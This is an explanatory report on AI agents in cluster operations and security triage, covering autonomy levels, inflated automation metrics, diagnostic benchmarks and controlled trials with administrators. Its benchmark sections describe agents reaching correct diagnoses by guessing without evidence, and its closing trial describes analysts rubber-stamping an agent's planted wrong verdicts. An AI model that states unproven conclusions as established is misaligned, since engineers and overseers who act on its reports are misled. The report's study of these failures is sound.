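# How much of cluster operations, deployment and security administration AI agents already do

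## The work of running a computing cluster, and how its automation is measured

A computing cluster is a group of servers, often many thousands, that an organisation runs as one pool of machines. Search engines, payment systems and the training of AI models all depend on clusters. But disks fail, software has bugs, and a careless change can take down a service that millions of people use. The engineering discipline of keeping large software services running is called site reliability engineering (SRE), and its practitioners are called SREs.

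Between 2024 and 2026, cloud companies and AI developers handed parts of this work to AI agents. An agent here is a program that uses a large language model to read a system's records, call software tools and, if its owners allow it, change the system itself. It is hard to establish how much of the work agents now do, because companies count different things under the same word and much of the work was already automated before agents were introduced.

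### What the administrators do

Monitoring software on every server records how many requests arrive, how many fail, how long each takes and how full the disks are. The *Introduction* to Google's 2016 book on SRE lists three valid outputs of monitoring: an alert, which a person must act on at once; a ticket, which a person must act on within days; and a log, which nobody reads unless something else prompts them to. It says that software should do the interpreting, and that a system has a basic flaw if someone has to read an email and work out whether it matters.

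An incident is an event that degrades a service, or threatens to, and needs a response. The engineers on call begin with triage, which means deciding which alerts are real and urgent and who should handle them. Root cause analysis is the search for the fault that produced the symptoms. Mitigation is any action that stops the harm, whether or not it repairs the fault. For example, rolling back a program to last week's version stops users from seeing errors, even though the bug remains in the new code. Actuation means carrying out a change on a live system, as opposed to proposing one.

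Companies measure how long incidents last in two ways. Time to mitigate is the average time from the start of an incident until the harm stops. Time to resolve is counted until the team closes the incident, which may be days later.

Google's engineers traced roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. This is why deployment, the work of putting new software onto the servers, usually happens in stages. A team sends the new version to a small share of machines (a canary), watches it, and then widens the release. It can also put new code behind a feature flag, a switch that turns deployed code on or off without a new release. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, points out that if the feature causes problems, the team can switch it off without rolling back the release.

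Engineers change servers, networks and permissions in a similar way. They describe the setup they want in files, and tools build or alter the real systems to match. This is called infrastructure as code, and its danger is that one mistaken line can delete a working network.

Access provisioning means granting, changing and removing permissions for people and programs. Google once let many of its engineers log in to machines with full administrator rights. It later replaced those logins with a service that records who asked for what and checks each request against a list of permissions, so being allowed to install software on a machine doesn't also let someone read its logs. The security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches for attacks, sorts alerts and responds, for instance by cutting a compromised server off from the network. It sorts alerts much as reliability engineers do,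 except that an attacker may be trying to make an alert look harmless.

### What fixed rules already did

Long before language models, fixed rules handled a large part of this work. They restart a program when it crashes, start more copies when traffic passes a threshold (autoscaling), and put the old version back if errors jump when a release reaches its first servers. With that last rule in place, developers no longer need to watch their releases go out, according to AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation*.

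Automation could save a great deal of time. Moving the main copy of Google's advertising database to another machine once took 30 to 90 minutes. In 2009 the team finished Decider, a program that did it in under 30 seconds in 95% of cases, and the time the team spent on routine operations fell by 95%. Google reports that under Borg, the system that assigns programs to machines across its clusters, thousands of machines entered service, failed or went for repair every day with no effort from site reliability engineers (SREs).

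Automation rules fail in cases nobody foresaw. To make one large storage cluster faster, Google's engineers had left the first disk on its machines unused. A year later, a set-up program treated an unused first disk as the sign of an empty machine and wiped the entire cluster. Live copies elsewhere saved the data. In *From Reactive to Autonomous*, an account of network operations at Microsoft's Azure cloud, Malik (2026) writes that a rule holds a condition and an action but no reasoning, and cannot express a partial match. Malik adds that when a new kind of failure fits none of the conditions, the system may do nothing and raise no alarm.

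*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey by Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), distinguishes agents from fixed pipelines by their ability to choose the next step. A fixed pipeline takes the same path through every incident, while an agent picks its next query or action based on what the last one returned. It might find slow requests, look for recent deployments, compare the times, and call a person if the evidence does not settle the matter. This makes an agent less predictable. Malesevic and Heiser, in *AI in SRE*, warn that AI-based systems do not always behave deterministically, and they see no need for Google to replace automation that already works.

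Agents mostly get the work that rule-based automation doesn't handle. When Borg repairs a machine, the failure never becomes an incident, so evaluations of agents don't count it in their totals.

### Google's autonomy levels

An autonomy level measures how many steps of a task run without a person. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, sets out a scale from L0 to L4 and assigns each function to a person or to automation.

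| Level | Monitor | Investigate | "Mitigate" (approve) | Actuate | Self-direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Automation | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Automation | Automation | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Automation | Automation | Person | Automation | Person |
| L3, high | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation | Person |
| L4, full | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation |

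Self-direction means planning several steps, checking the result of each and changing course if one fails.

The third column is headed "Mitigate", but the prose explanation of the levels puts approval in its place, meaning a yes or no to a plan before anyone carries it out. Approval is the only reading that makes sense of L2, where automation does the actuating and a person performs the third column's function. It also fits older theory. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated taking in information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so that designers could decide how far to automate each one.

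The table and the prose also differ on monitoring. The table assigns it to automation even at L0, whereas in the prose people do everything at L0 and automation takes on monitoring only at L1. The table is closer to practice, since Google has long expected software to interpret its own measurements and to call a person only when action is needed. By the table's division, L0 and L1 differ only in who investigates.

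Each level requires more proof than the one before. L1 requires little beyond useful tools that engineers adopt. L2 requires proposals good enough to trust and a safe way to execute them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues treat the move to L3 as the critical one because, in specific, well-defined cases, it removes the approval gate, the point at which an agent must wait for a person's consent. L4 requires an agent to manage situations that no simple playbook covers.

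Automation levels describe individual actions better than whole products. Google's AI Operator, for example, works at L2 on critical operations and at L3 on minor incidents. The software that executes agents' plans at Google can also lower a single request from L3 to L2 when the request's risk score rises, and a person then has to approve it.

### One bad release at five levels

In an invented example, a team releases version 8.2 of an online shop's login service on a Tuesday morning. The new version does not always return the database connections it uses, but this bug takes time to cause failures, so the release passes the automatic checks at every stage. At one in the afternoon the connections run out, and the share of logins that fail rises from 0.1% to 6%. Another team had changed a network setting ten minutes earlier, which is a plausible explanation but not the cause. The correct response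 is to roll back to version 8.1.

At L0, the only automated step is the alert from the monitoring software. The engineer on call reads the logs, rules out the network change, links the errors to the morning's release, decides to roll it back and types the commands.

At L1, the alert she opens comes with a hypothesis that open connections have risen steadily since 8.2 went out, hours before anyone changed the network. She checks the evidence, decides what to do, and types the commands herself. At L2, the agent has also prepared the rollback, specifying the exact version and the list of servers. She reads and approves the plan, and the agent carries it out.

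At L3, the agent rolls back the release without asking, provided the team has put recent releases of this service on the list of what the agent may roll back. The engineer gets a notification.

L4 looks the same as L3 unless something goes wrong. Suppose the rollback brings failures down only to 2%, because thousands of customers' phones keep retrying their failed logins and swamp the service. The L3 agent has no further step on its list and calls the engineer. An L4 agent would find out why the service had not recovered, limit the retries, watch the error rate return to normal and then lift the limit. In all five versions, somebody still has to fix the bug in 8.2.

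Outside Google, the level numbers have different meanings. Zhao and colleagues also use a scale from L0 to L4, but their L2 agent can only query records, and a rollback with a person's consent counts as L3. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, Malik (2026) assigns level 2 to an agent that acts alone and has people review its work afterwards. *CAI Fluency* (2025) uses a scale from 0 to 5 for security work, adapted from the one for self-driving cars, and places automated incident triage at level 3. Depending on the scale, a "level 2" agent may therefore be unable to change the live system, need consent to change it, or be free to change it without consent.

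It also matters whether a system is graded on what it was designed to do or on what it did. Zhao and colleagues graded systems by the authority they exercised when their makers evaluated them. Of 22 systems that use language models, 14 only gave advice, six investigated but could not change anything, and two could make changes, both within narrow limits.

### Five counts that pass for one

An agent's level defines what it is allowed to do. Reports use five quantities to measure how often it does it, and tend to conflate them. The example below covers an invented month in which a company has 1,000 incidents.

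| What the company counts | Incidents | Share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looked at the incident | 800 | 80% |
| The agent diagnosed it correctly | 520 | 52% |
| The agent proposed an action for approval | 400 | 40% |
| The agent took an action after approval | 180 | 18% |
| The agent closed the incident alone | 60 | 6% |

The company could truthfully publish any of the five figures as its "automation rate". It could also change the denominator. If it lets the agent act alone only on full disks and expired certificates, and those made up 75 of the 1,000 incidents, it could report that the agent closed 60 of 75 (80%) instead of 60 of 1,000 (6%).

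Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (August 2026) reported that the company's operations agent had processed more than 1.5 million incidents and resolved "up to 50%" of them without a person. The first figure counts every incident the agent looked at. Because "up to" makes 50% a maximum, multiplying the two figures to get 750,000 does not give a reliable count of the incidents it resolved alone.

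The wording used for the same figure also varies. On 10 March 2026, Microsoft reported over 35,000 "incidents mitigated" by the same agent. A month later, AbdulAziz (2026), in *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows*, again gave a figure of over 35,000, but for incidents "handled autonomously". An incident is mitigated when the harm stops, whether or not a person approved the action. "Handled autonomously" suggests that no person took part, but it could include an investigation that ends in a note to the engineer.

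How accurate an agent's diagnoses appear depends heavily on who judges them. When AWS made its own agent generally available in March 2026, it cited 94% accuracy in finding root causes, a figure that came from customers who had tried the preview. Audible, the audiobook company, reported 84% for the same agent in a testimonial that AWS published. At Microsoft, according to AbdulAziz, the agent's root cause analyses covered more than 90% of one service's incidents, and 89% of engineers' responses to them were positive. The 89% measures opinion rather than accuracy, since an engineer may well respond positively to a wrong answer that pointed her in the right direction.

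Proposals and approved actions are easy to confuse because the same product produces both. The AWS agent, now called AWS Ops Agent, drafts the exact operation, its target and the steps to undo it, and AWS promises that nothing runs until a person approves. A count of drafts would include those that people rejected or ignored.

The most impressive percentages are for incidents that agents resolve alone, and these depend most on which incidents are counted. Malik reports that agents in Azure's network resolved 96.6% of "qualified" incidents without human intervention. An incident qualifies if it falls into a category that the agents may handle. There were 12 such categories at first and 47 six months later. The network had about 3,000 incidents a day when the project began, and the agents' share of all incidents depends on how many qualified. If the next categories added are harder, the percentage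 may well fall while the agents take on more of the work.

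## Benchmarks: how well agents diagnose and repair faults in test systems

The accuracy figures that AWS and Audible published depend on people judging, after a real outage, whether the agent found the cause. In benchmarks, researchers break a test system on purpose, so they know the cause in advance and can give every agent the same faults. However, the test systems are small, and the faults are limited to those somebody thought of beforehand.

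### How a fault becomes a score

Most of these benchmarks use Kubernetes, open-source software that assigns programs to the machines of a cluster and restarts them when they fail. Researchers install a demonstration application on Kubernetes, made of microservices, which are small programs that each do one job and call one another over the network. Examples include Online Boutique, a mock shop with 11 services, and Train Ticket, a mock railway booking site with 41. Another program simulates customer traffic so that faults have visible effects.

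*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 problems of this kind. In one, software changes the network port of the service that handles user accounts, and requests start to fail. The agent can search logs and metrics, follow a request from service to service, and run Kubernetes commands. It first submits a written diagnosis and then tries to repair the system. A language model grades the diagnosis with nine yes/no questions on whether the agent named the right component, the specific fault and the extent of the damage. Its verdicts matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 diagnoses. To grade the repair, software checks that the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

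Clark and colleagues tested Stratus, an agent built for reliability work, and two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with several models. Depending on the combination, the agents diagnosed between 38.1% and 72.6% of the problems and mitigated between 40.4% and 78.5%. Results differed by up to 40% between kinds of failure. The agents handled faults in the application well but did much worse on faults in the hardware or operating system and on failures that continue after their original cause is gone. In one problem of this last kind, a brief shortage of processor time makes requests time out, each service retries up to 30 times, and the retries keep the application down after the shortage ends.

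### ITBench in 2025 and 2026

A year earlier, *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025) tested agents on 102 scenarios from several branches of IT administration. Agents using the best models of the time resolved only 11.4% of the site reliability engineering (SRE) scenarios.

IBM, which developed ITBench, later worked with the testing company Artificial Analysis on a new version, *ITBench-AA* (2026), in which agents only diagnose faults and no longer repair them. In each of 59 tasks, the agent gets saved logs, metrics, alerts and configuration from a Kubernetes incident and has to list the components that caused it. When the benchmark appeared in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46%. On the latest leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56.2%, ahead of Step 5 Preview (55.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (52.5%). GPT-6 Astra, which is newer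 than GPT-5.6 Sol, used the fewest turns per task but is not among the top three.

The 11.4% score is for resolving live faults and the 56.2% score is for naming causes from saved files, so the rise is not a fivefold improvement. The newer score is also strict. If the real cause is a single network rule, an agent that lists only that rule gets 100% for the attempt, and one that leaves it out gets nothing. An agent that lists the rule and one other component gets 50%, though an engineer might be quite happy with that list. GPT-5.6 Sol must therefore have found every true cause in at least 56% of its attempts, and probably in more.

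### Correct answers without the evidence

In live tests, the same fault can do more damage in one run than in the next, depending on traffic and retries. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Cloud-OpsBench* by recording the broken system. They injected each fault into a real four-machine cluster and checked that it caused the intended failure. Then they ran 12 diagnostic tools and stored the answers, on average 599 per case for Online Boutique and 1,708 for Train Ticket. Agents query the recording as if it were live, and all get the same answers. Of 800 planned faults, 754 produced a stable, diagnosable failure and became the benchmark's cases. They cover 57 types of fault, from exhausted storage quotas to memory leaks.

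The agent has to name both the faulty component and the type of fault, choosing each from a list of allowed answers. Joint accuracy is the share of cases in which both are right. Wang and colleagues tested eleven models in a simple loop called ReAct, in which the model reasons, runs a tool, reads the result and repeats, for at most 20 steps. Joint accuracy averaged 0.59 on Online Boutique, where GLM-5.1 scored highest at 0.78, and 0.49 on Train Ticket, where GPT-5 scored highest at 0.68. The table gives results for five of the models. "Full evidence" is the share of all cases in which the agent collected everything needed to confirm the cause, whether or not its answer was right.

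| Model | Online Boutique: correct | Online Boutique: full evidence | Train Ticket: correct | Train Ticket: full evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

Several of the eleven models date from 2025, so the scores probably understate what the best current models would achieve. The pattern of errors is more informative than the scores. On Online Boutique, GPT-5 named the right component in 86% of cases but the right type of fault in only 69%. On Train Ticket, some models identified the type of fault more often than the component. When a shared database fails, the errors appear in the logs of the services that use it, and agents blamed those services.

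Accuracy also depended heavily on the kind of fault. GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy Train Ticket cases, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which are slowdowns in which every component can look healthy. The best result on the hard cases was 29%, by Qwen3.5-Plus.

To find out whether agents had grounds for their answers, Wang and colleagues wrote down the facts that would prove each cause. In one case, a Kubernetes routing rule sends traffic only to copies of a program that carry the label "production", and the running copies lack it. The proof has this form:

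M1 and (M4 or (M2 and M3))

M1 is the fact that the rule finds no copies to send traffic to. M2 is the label the rule requires, M3 is the labels the copies actually have, and M4 is a configuration file that shows both. An agent that checks M1 and M2 and then guesses M3 will give the right answer without proving it.

GPT-5 was right without full evidence in 33.1% of the Online Boutique cases and 29.4% of the Train Ticket cases. On Online Boutique, these made up nearly half of its correct answers. Wang and colleagues read 100 such investigations by three models. In 73, the agent stopped at a telling error message without tracing where it came from. In 22, it guessed among explanations that the evidence did not rule out. In the other five, it found valid proof that the researchers' list did not include.

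A correct diagnosis reached by luck may still help an engineer, but it causes trouble when someone has to act on it. In one Train Ticket case, an agent correctly reported that the login service was calling its database on the wrong port, 34001. It never looked up the port the database was using, 3306, so it could not have written the correction.

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in 5,000 diagnostic runs on another benchmark in *Beyond Fault Localization*. Agents were better at identifying which services a fault had reached than at working out how it had spread between them, even when they had correctly named its source. Their accuracy fell as the chain of services grew longer. Lu and colleagues then added two checks to the agents, one to keep the diagnosis tied to the evidence and one to verify it. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, so at least part of the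 weakness can be fixed without a better model.

### Simple agents against hand-built ones

A harness is the program that feeds a model data and carries out its actions. Wang and colleagues put GLM-5.1 into five harnesses, each with a limit of 50 tool calls. In Codex, it reached a joint accuracy of 0.86 on Online Boutique and 0.67 on Train Ticket, compared with 0.81 and 0.55 in the ReAct loop. The share of Train Ticket cases with full evidence rose from 38% to 81%. The same model can evidently be much more thorough if its harness lets it keep working.

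For years, researchers built specialized harnesses for root cause analysis, with fixed stages, written procedures or several agents that vote. In October, *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these harnesses still improve diagnosis. It compared five hand-built agents, seven statistical and causal methods, and three simple harnesses on 90 cases from eight public datasets. The first simple harness sends the model a package of evidence in a single call, the second lets it query the data as a database, and the third is Codex, which writes its own analysis programs. A method scored a point for each case in which its first suspect was the faulty service, machine or program copy.

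| Type of method | First suspect correct |
|---|---|
| Simple harnesses | 65–77% |
| Hand-built agents | 16–53% |
| Statistical and causal methods | 6–39% |
| Random guessing | 5.5% |

The LLM figures are averages over the mid-tier models GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. With the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex averaged 87.0%, and its three passes all fell between 86.7% and 87.8%. Three passes with GPT-6 Luna gave 62%, 69% and 76%, so a single-pass result from a weaker model can be off by several points in either direction.

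One case illustrates why fixed procedures did badly. A shop's inventory service was unreachable, and the cart service, which depends on it, was logging refused connections. The inventory service produced no errors because no requests were reaching it. A hand-built agent called FoA chose a procedure that did not include reading logs, and wrongly identified the cart service as the source of the fault. Another, mABC, followed the failing calls from the shop's front page and also stopped at the cart service. All three simple harnesses found the refused connections and correctly identified the inventory service.

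The comparison is somewhat unfair to FoA. Its designers assumed that the alert would state the type of fault, but Bi and colleagues withheld that information from every method because it would have revealed the answer. They also had to rebuild three of the five agents from published descriptions because no code was available. They did not retest any agent with its fixed steps removed, which would have shown directly whether those steps caused the errors. Still, the simple harnesses did better on every model on which both kinds ran, and they were cheap. Codex with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right in 85.6% of cases, at about five cents per case. A company that wants a diagnostic agent should probably try a general coding agent first.

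### Sixty faults in ninety minutes

In all the tests described so far, the agent has a single, known incident to deal with. An on-call engineer has to work out from a stream of alerts whether there is an incident at all, and several incidents may overlap. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tries to reproduce these conditions. In each run, software injects about 60 faults into a live application at an increasing rate over an hour, followed by half an hour of observation. On average, about six faults are active at a time. Some are introduced, as many real faults are, by plausible code changes that pass their tests and go out through the normal release process.

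The benchmark starts the agent every two minutes and stops it after 110 seconds. The agent keeps its notes between runs. Its 19 tools let it read data, report incidents, restart programs, roll back releases and patch code. The software removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, and a repair counts only if the agent completes it before then.

Tian and colleagues combine three achievements into one score:

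Marathon-Score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × average of (a + ab + abc)/3

For each fault, *a* is 1 if the agent linked it to the right alerts, *b* is 1 if the agent also named the responsible service and the faulty code or setting, and *c* is 1 if the agent repaired it. Each is 0 otherwise. An agent that linked a fault to its alerts and located it but did not repair it earns two thirds of a point for that fault. If the agent attempts any forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords, *d* is 1 and the whole score is halved, but no agent attempted one.

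Each method that uses a language model ran with two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows the better of the two results for six of the ten methods.

| Method | Linked to alerts | Located | Repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent (fixed rules group alerts, a model diagnoses) | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook (fixed rules only, no model) | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
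| ORBIT (keeps a record of open incidents) | 76.8% | 0.9% | 0% | 25.9 |
| ReAct | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| Codex | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 14.3 |

No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. Only Keep-agent took any fault through all three stages, and it did so three times in six runs. ORBIT scored over 25 points without changing anything in the system. The runbook, a fixed table of responses such as a rollback when errors rise and a restart when a program fails, easily beat both coding agents.

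This seems to contradict Bi and colleagues' finding that Codex beat everything else, but the conditions were very different. Bi and colleagues gave Codex up to an hour for one incident and let it write its own analysis programs. In SRE-Marathon, Codex had less than two minutes at a time for several simultaneous faults, and Tian and colleagues had switched off its ability to run its own programs. Fixed rules take almost no time to sort alerts, which may be why the two leading methods rely on them. Neither study varied the time limit alone, so this explanation is a guess.

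The time limit probably also explains much of the failure to repair. Among methods that repaired anything, the fastest took a median of 411 seconds, nearly seven minutes, and many faults did not last that long. In one run, Claude Code correctly identified a service with a bad release, then tried two configuration changes that did not help and a patch that the safety rules rejected. When it rolled the release back, the fault had two minutes left, and the rollback did not take effect in time.

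When Tian and colleagues left faults in place until the end of the run, the ReAct agent repaired 50% of them in runs with five faults and 18.3% in runs with ten, compared with 0.6% in the full marathon. Other conditions also changed, including the interval between visits, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the load. The results still suggest that the near-zero repair rate reflects cheap models working with little time rather than a general inability to repair faults.

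Besides being hasty, the agents in the marathon usually applied the wrong remedy to the right service when they acted. Of the 46 actions that ReAct took with Kimi K2.5, 44 targeted faults that it never repaired.

In *ARGUS*, a Swedish study, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) built an agent that could read a company's Kubernetes data but not change anything. It named the correct cause of all ten faults they injected. Six on-call engineers at the company trusted its diagnoses but doubted its recommended fixes. The study is too small to establish a rate, but its result agrees with the marathon's.

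SREGym is the main evidence that agents can often repair a fault if it is the only one and there is time. Agents there mitigated up to 78.5% of problems, with one incident at a time and nobody removing the fault while they worked. Those conditions may well hold for an engineer on a quiet shift, but they would not during a large outage.

### Infrastructure code and security

Benchmarks of other administrative work are less developed. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on infrastructure management, which includes infrastructure as code. It classifies the work by the system layer affected, the stage in the system's life and the risk. Gao and colleagues ran 18 combinations of agent and model three times on each of 12 tasks. Each task is worth more than eight percentage points, so small differences between agents mean little. The researchers plan to expand the benchmark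 to between 40 and 60 tasks, including redesigning a system after an incident.

Agents resolved 25.2% of the security scenarios in the 2025 ITBench, more than twice their rate on reliability scenarios. The security scenarios came from the work of a chief information security officer and involved complying with security rules, for example by writing policies that a cluster then enforces. They did not involve investigating an attack, so the figure gives little idea of how an agent would do in a security operations centre. It is also more than a year old. ITBench-AA began with reliability tasks only, and Artificial Analysis and IBM intend to add security tasks.

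### From test clusters to real ones

Benchmark faults are known types almost by definition. In Cloud-OpsBench, the agent receives a list that always includes the correct answer, which an engineer facing a new kind of failure would not have. The demonstration applications are also public and shared by several benchmarks, so models may have seen them in training. Tian and colleagues wrote new code defects partly for this reason, and Bi and colleagues instructed Codex not to try to identify the dataset.

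Even when agents have records of the same types of fault, their accuracy may not improve. Wang and colleagues gave three models records of successful past investigations that had begun with similar symptoms. Average accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.79 on Online Boutique but fell from 0.58 to 0.56 on Train Ticket. Similar symptoms can have different causes, so a past record can lead an agent to the wrong one. The past cases and the test cases covered the same types of fault, so the experiment did not test how agents handle types missing from their records.

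The tests are also short. Runs in SRE-Marathon, the longest of them, last about 90 minutes, while real clusters accumulate changes for years. The Google storage cluster's data was wiped because of a decision about disks made a year earlier, and a 90-minute run cannot contain such a fault. Cloud-OpsBench explicitly excludes faults whose diagnosis needs a long history. Short runs also cannot show whether an agent's repairs cause trouble weeks later.

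A more basic difficulty is knowing what would have happened without the agent. Kubernetes restarts failed programs by itself, and many faults clear up without intervention. Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026), in *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, argued in May that most published claims about such agents cannot be proved wrong, because nobody runs the same system with the agent switched off. They also criticised small samples and selection bias. They were wrong that no existing benchmark covers operations, since ITBench had appeared a year before, but their experiment supports the rest of the argument.

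In that experiment, Odmark and colleagues tested whether an agent improves when it can look up reports of past incidents. The agent seemed at first to improve by 19%, but this was due to selection bias, because the runs with and without past reports also differed in other ways. A controlled comparison over 60 runs found a gain of 3.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also found that small samples had exaggerated effects roughly threefold.

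SRE-Marathon does include runs without an agent, but comparisons with them are noisy. With Kimi K2.5, ORBIT took no action, yet users suffered 7% less disruption than in the run without an agent. OpsMem, another of the ten methods, took only five actions in three runs with the same model, and disruption was 24% higher. Differences of this size evidently arise even when the agent does little or nothing. Tian and colleagues used only one run without an agent as the reference for each comparison, and they would need many more to tell whether an agent had reduced disruption.

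Neither Cloud-OpsBench nor SRE-Marathon tested on-call engineers on its faults, so it is unclear whether a joint accuracy of 0.68 on Train Ticket is better or worse than a person would achieve with the same 12 tools.

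## Controlled experiments with administrators and on-call engineers

Benchmarks test agents working alone, but most companies first give an agent to someone who already does the job. To measure how much it helps, researchers run trials in which they randomly choose which administrators get the tool, give everyone the same tasks and compare the two groups. Because the groups differ at the start only by chance, a large difference in their results is probably due to the tool.

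Most of these trials come from companies testing their own products. The companies chose the tasks, how to score them and what to publish, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

### Checking who may sign in

Companies use Microsoft Entra, a cloud service, to manage who can sign in to what. Its Conditional Access policies set conditions for access, such as requiring a company laptop to open the payroll system. Policies accumulate and overlap, and a missing one can let an attacker in.

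Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that reviews conditional access policies and suggests changes. They recruited 162 identity administrators through the freelance marketplace Upwork, 129 of whom reported more than three years' experience. One group of 79 could see the agent's suggestions, and the other 83 people could not. Everyone worked in the real Entra software, with read-only access to a small organisation's simulated data. Both groups could use web searches and other AI tools, and the fastest and most accurate people earned more.

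The four tasks were to find two policies to merge, identify missing standard security policies, plan the gradual rollout of a new policy, and add new users to the policies that should cover them. Each task had a maximum score of 1.

| Task | Score without agent | Score with agent | Minutes without agent | Minutes with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge policies | 0.44 | 0.60 | 32.6 | 13.0 |
| Find missing policies | 0.15 | 0.46 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
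| Plan a rollout | 0.72 | 0.85 | 16.4 | 11.4 |
| Add new users | 0.49 | 0.76 | 16.6 | 9.1 |
| All four | 1.80 | 2.66 | 61.9 | 40.4 |

The times for merging policies and adding users cover only people who answered correctly, so the columns do not add up to the totals.

The total score was 48% higher with the agent. The largest gain was in finding missing policies, where experienced administrators scored very low without the agent and still scored under half with it.

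The published time saving is 43%, although the average times in the table differ by only 35%. Bono and colleagues wanted to compare the groups at equal accuracy, since someone who gives up on a hard task finishes quickly. They fitted a straight line to the control group's results:

time = α + β × score

They then used the line to predict how long the control group would have needed to reach the agent users' average score, and compared that with the time the agent users took. The method assumes that people score higher because they spend longer. That is doubtful for finding missing policies, where the control group would have had to triple its score. The 35% figure is simpler and already a large saving.

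The trial tested only the four tasks that Microsoft designed the agent to do. It did not include an administrator's other work, such as negotiating access with a department head, so the 48% does not apply to the whole job.

The trial also had no group in which the agent worked alone. Microsoft grades the agent's merge suggestions in live use the same way it graded the administrators' answers, but the paper gives no score for the agent. The administrators who had the agent may have improved its suggestions, copied them or made them worse.

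### Sorting reported emails

Large companies ask their staff to report suspicious emails, and someone in the security operations centre has to read the reports. Most of the emails are harmless. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that labels each email as malicious or not and briefly explains why.

The 167 participants were security analysts from outside Microsoft. Each sorted 25 emails drawn from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which experts judged 11 to be malicious. The control group of 52 saw the emails in random order. A second group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it judged malicious at the front. A third group of 59 got the emails in the same order but did not know an agent had arranged them.

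The main result is that analysts with the agent would find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if the agent closed the emails it judged harmless and left them only the rest, as it does in the product. Bono calculated this rate after the trial, in which analysts sorted all 25 emails and none worked that fast.

Much of the gain comes from having fewer emails to review. About 12% of the 93 emails were malicious, so if an agent removed every harmless email and nothing else, an analyst would find about 8.5 times as many malicious emails per email opened without getting any better at her job. The gain per minute is smaller because people spent longer on each malicious email. Based on the third group's results, Bono attributes 83% of the improvement to the shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations.

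The size of the gain therefore depends on how many emails are malicious and how often the agent is right. Precision is the share of flagged emails that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious emails that the agent flags.

| Emails that are malicious | Agent's precision and recall | Malicious emails found per minute, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 6.5 times |
| 12% | 80% | 5.0 times |
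| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times |

The first row assumes 100% because the agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails. The sample had only 11 malicious emails, so the perfect score could easily be luck. In Microsoft's own measurements on large samples, precision and recall were close to 80%, so a figure of about 5 times is more realistic than 6.5 times.

The "77% better accuracy" has the same problem. It refers to the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and rose from 0.53 to 0.93. Precision rose from 0.42 to 1.00, but no other result was possible. People can't raise a false alarm if the agent never calls a harmless email malicious and they never see the harmless emails it closes. With the agent at 80%, the F1 score rose by 48%.

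At that level, recall may even have fallen. The control group caught 79% of malicious emails. An agent with 80% recall closes one malicious email in five before anyone reads it, and analysts confirmed 88% of the rest, so the agent and analysts together caught about 70%. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimated a loss of four percentage points, found that it was not statistically significant and concluded that the agent's speed did not reduce protection. The trial was too small to support that conclusion. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a range from a 16-point loss to an 8-point gain.

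### Whether the analysts checked the agent

A person who has to approve an agent's decisions may approve everything, a habit called rubber-stamping. The agent had made no mistakes, so Bono planted some. Each analyst's 25 emails included one harmless email with a "malicious" verdict and one malicious email with a "not malicious" verdict, both with plausible explanations. The control group sorted the same kinds of email without verdicts.

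| What the analyst did | With the agent's verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed a correct "malicious" verdict | 88% | 82% |
| Confirmed a correct "not malicious" verdict | 86% | 65% |
| Missed a false "malicious" verdict | 54% | 48% |
| Missed a false "not malicious" verdict | 46% | 17% |

Bono concluded that analysts did not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts uncritically. They spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did and were not significantly more likely to accept a false alarm. But they deferred to the agent when it called an email harmless. They missed nearly half of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, compared with about one in six for the control group.

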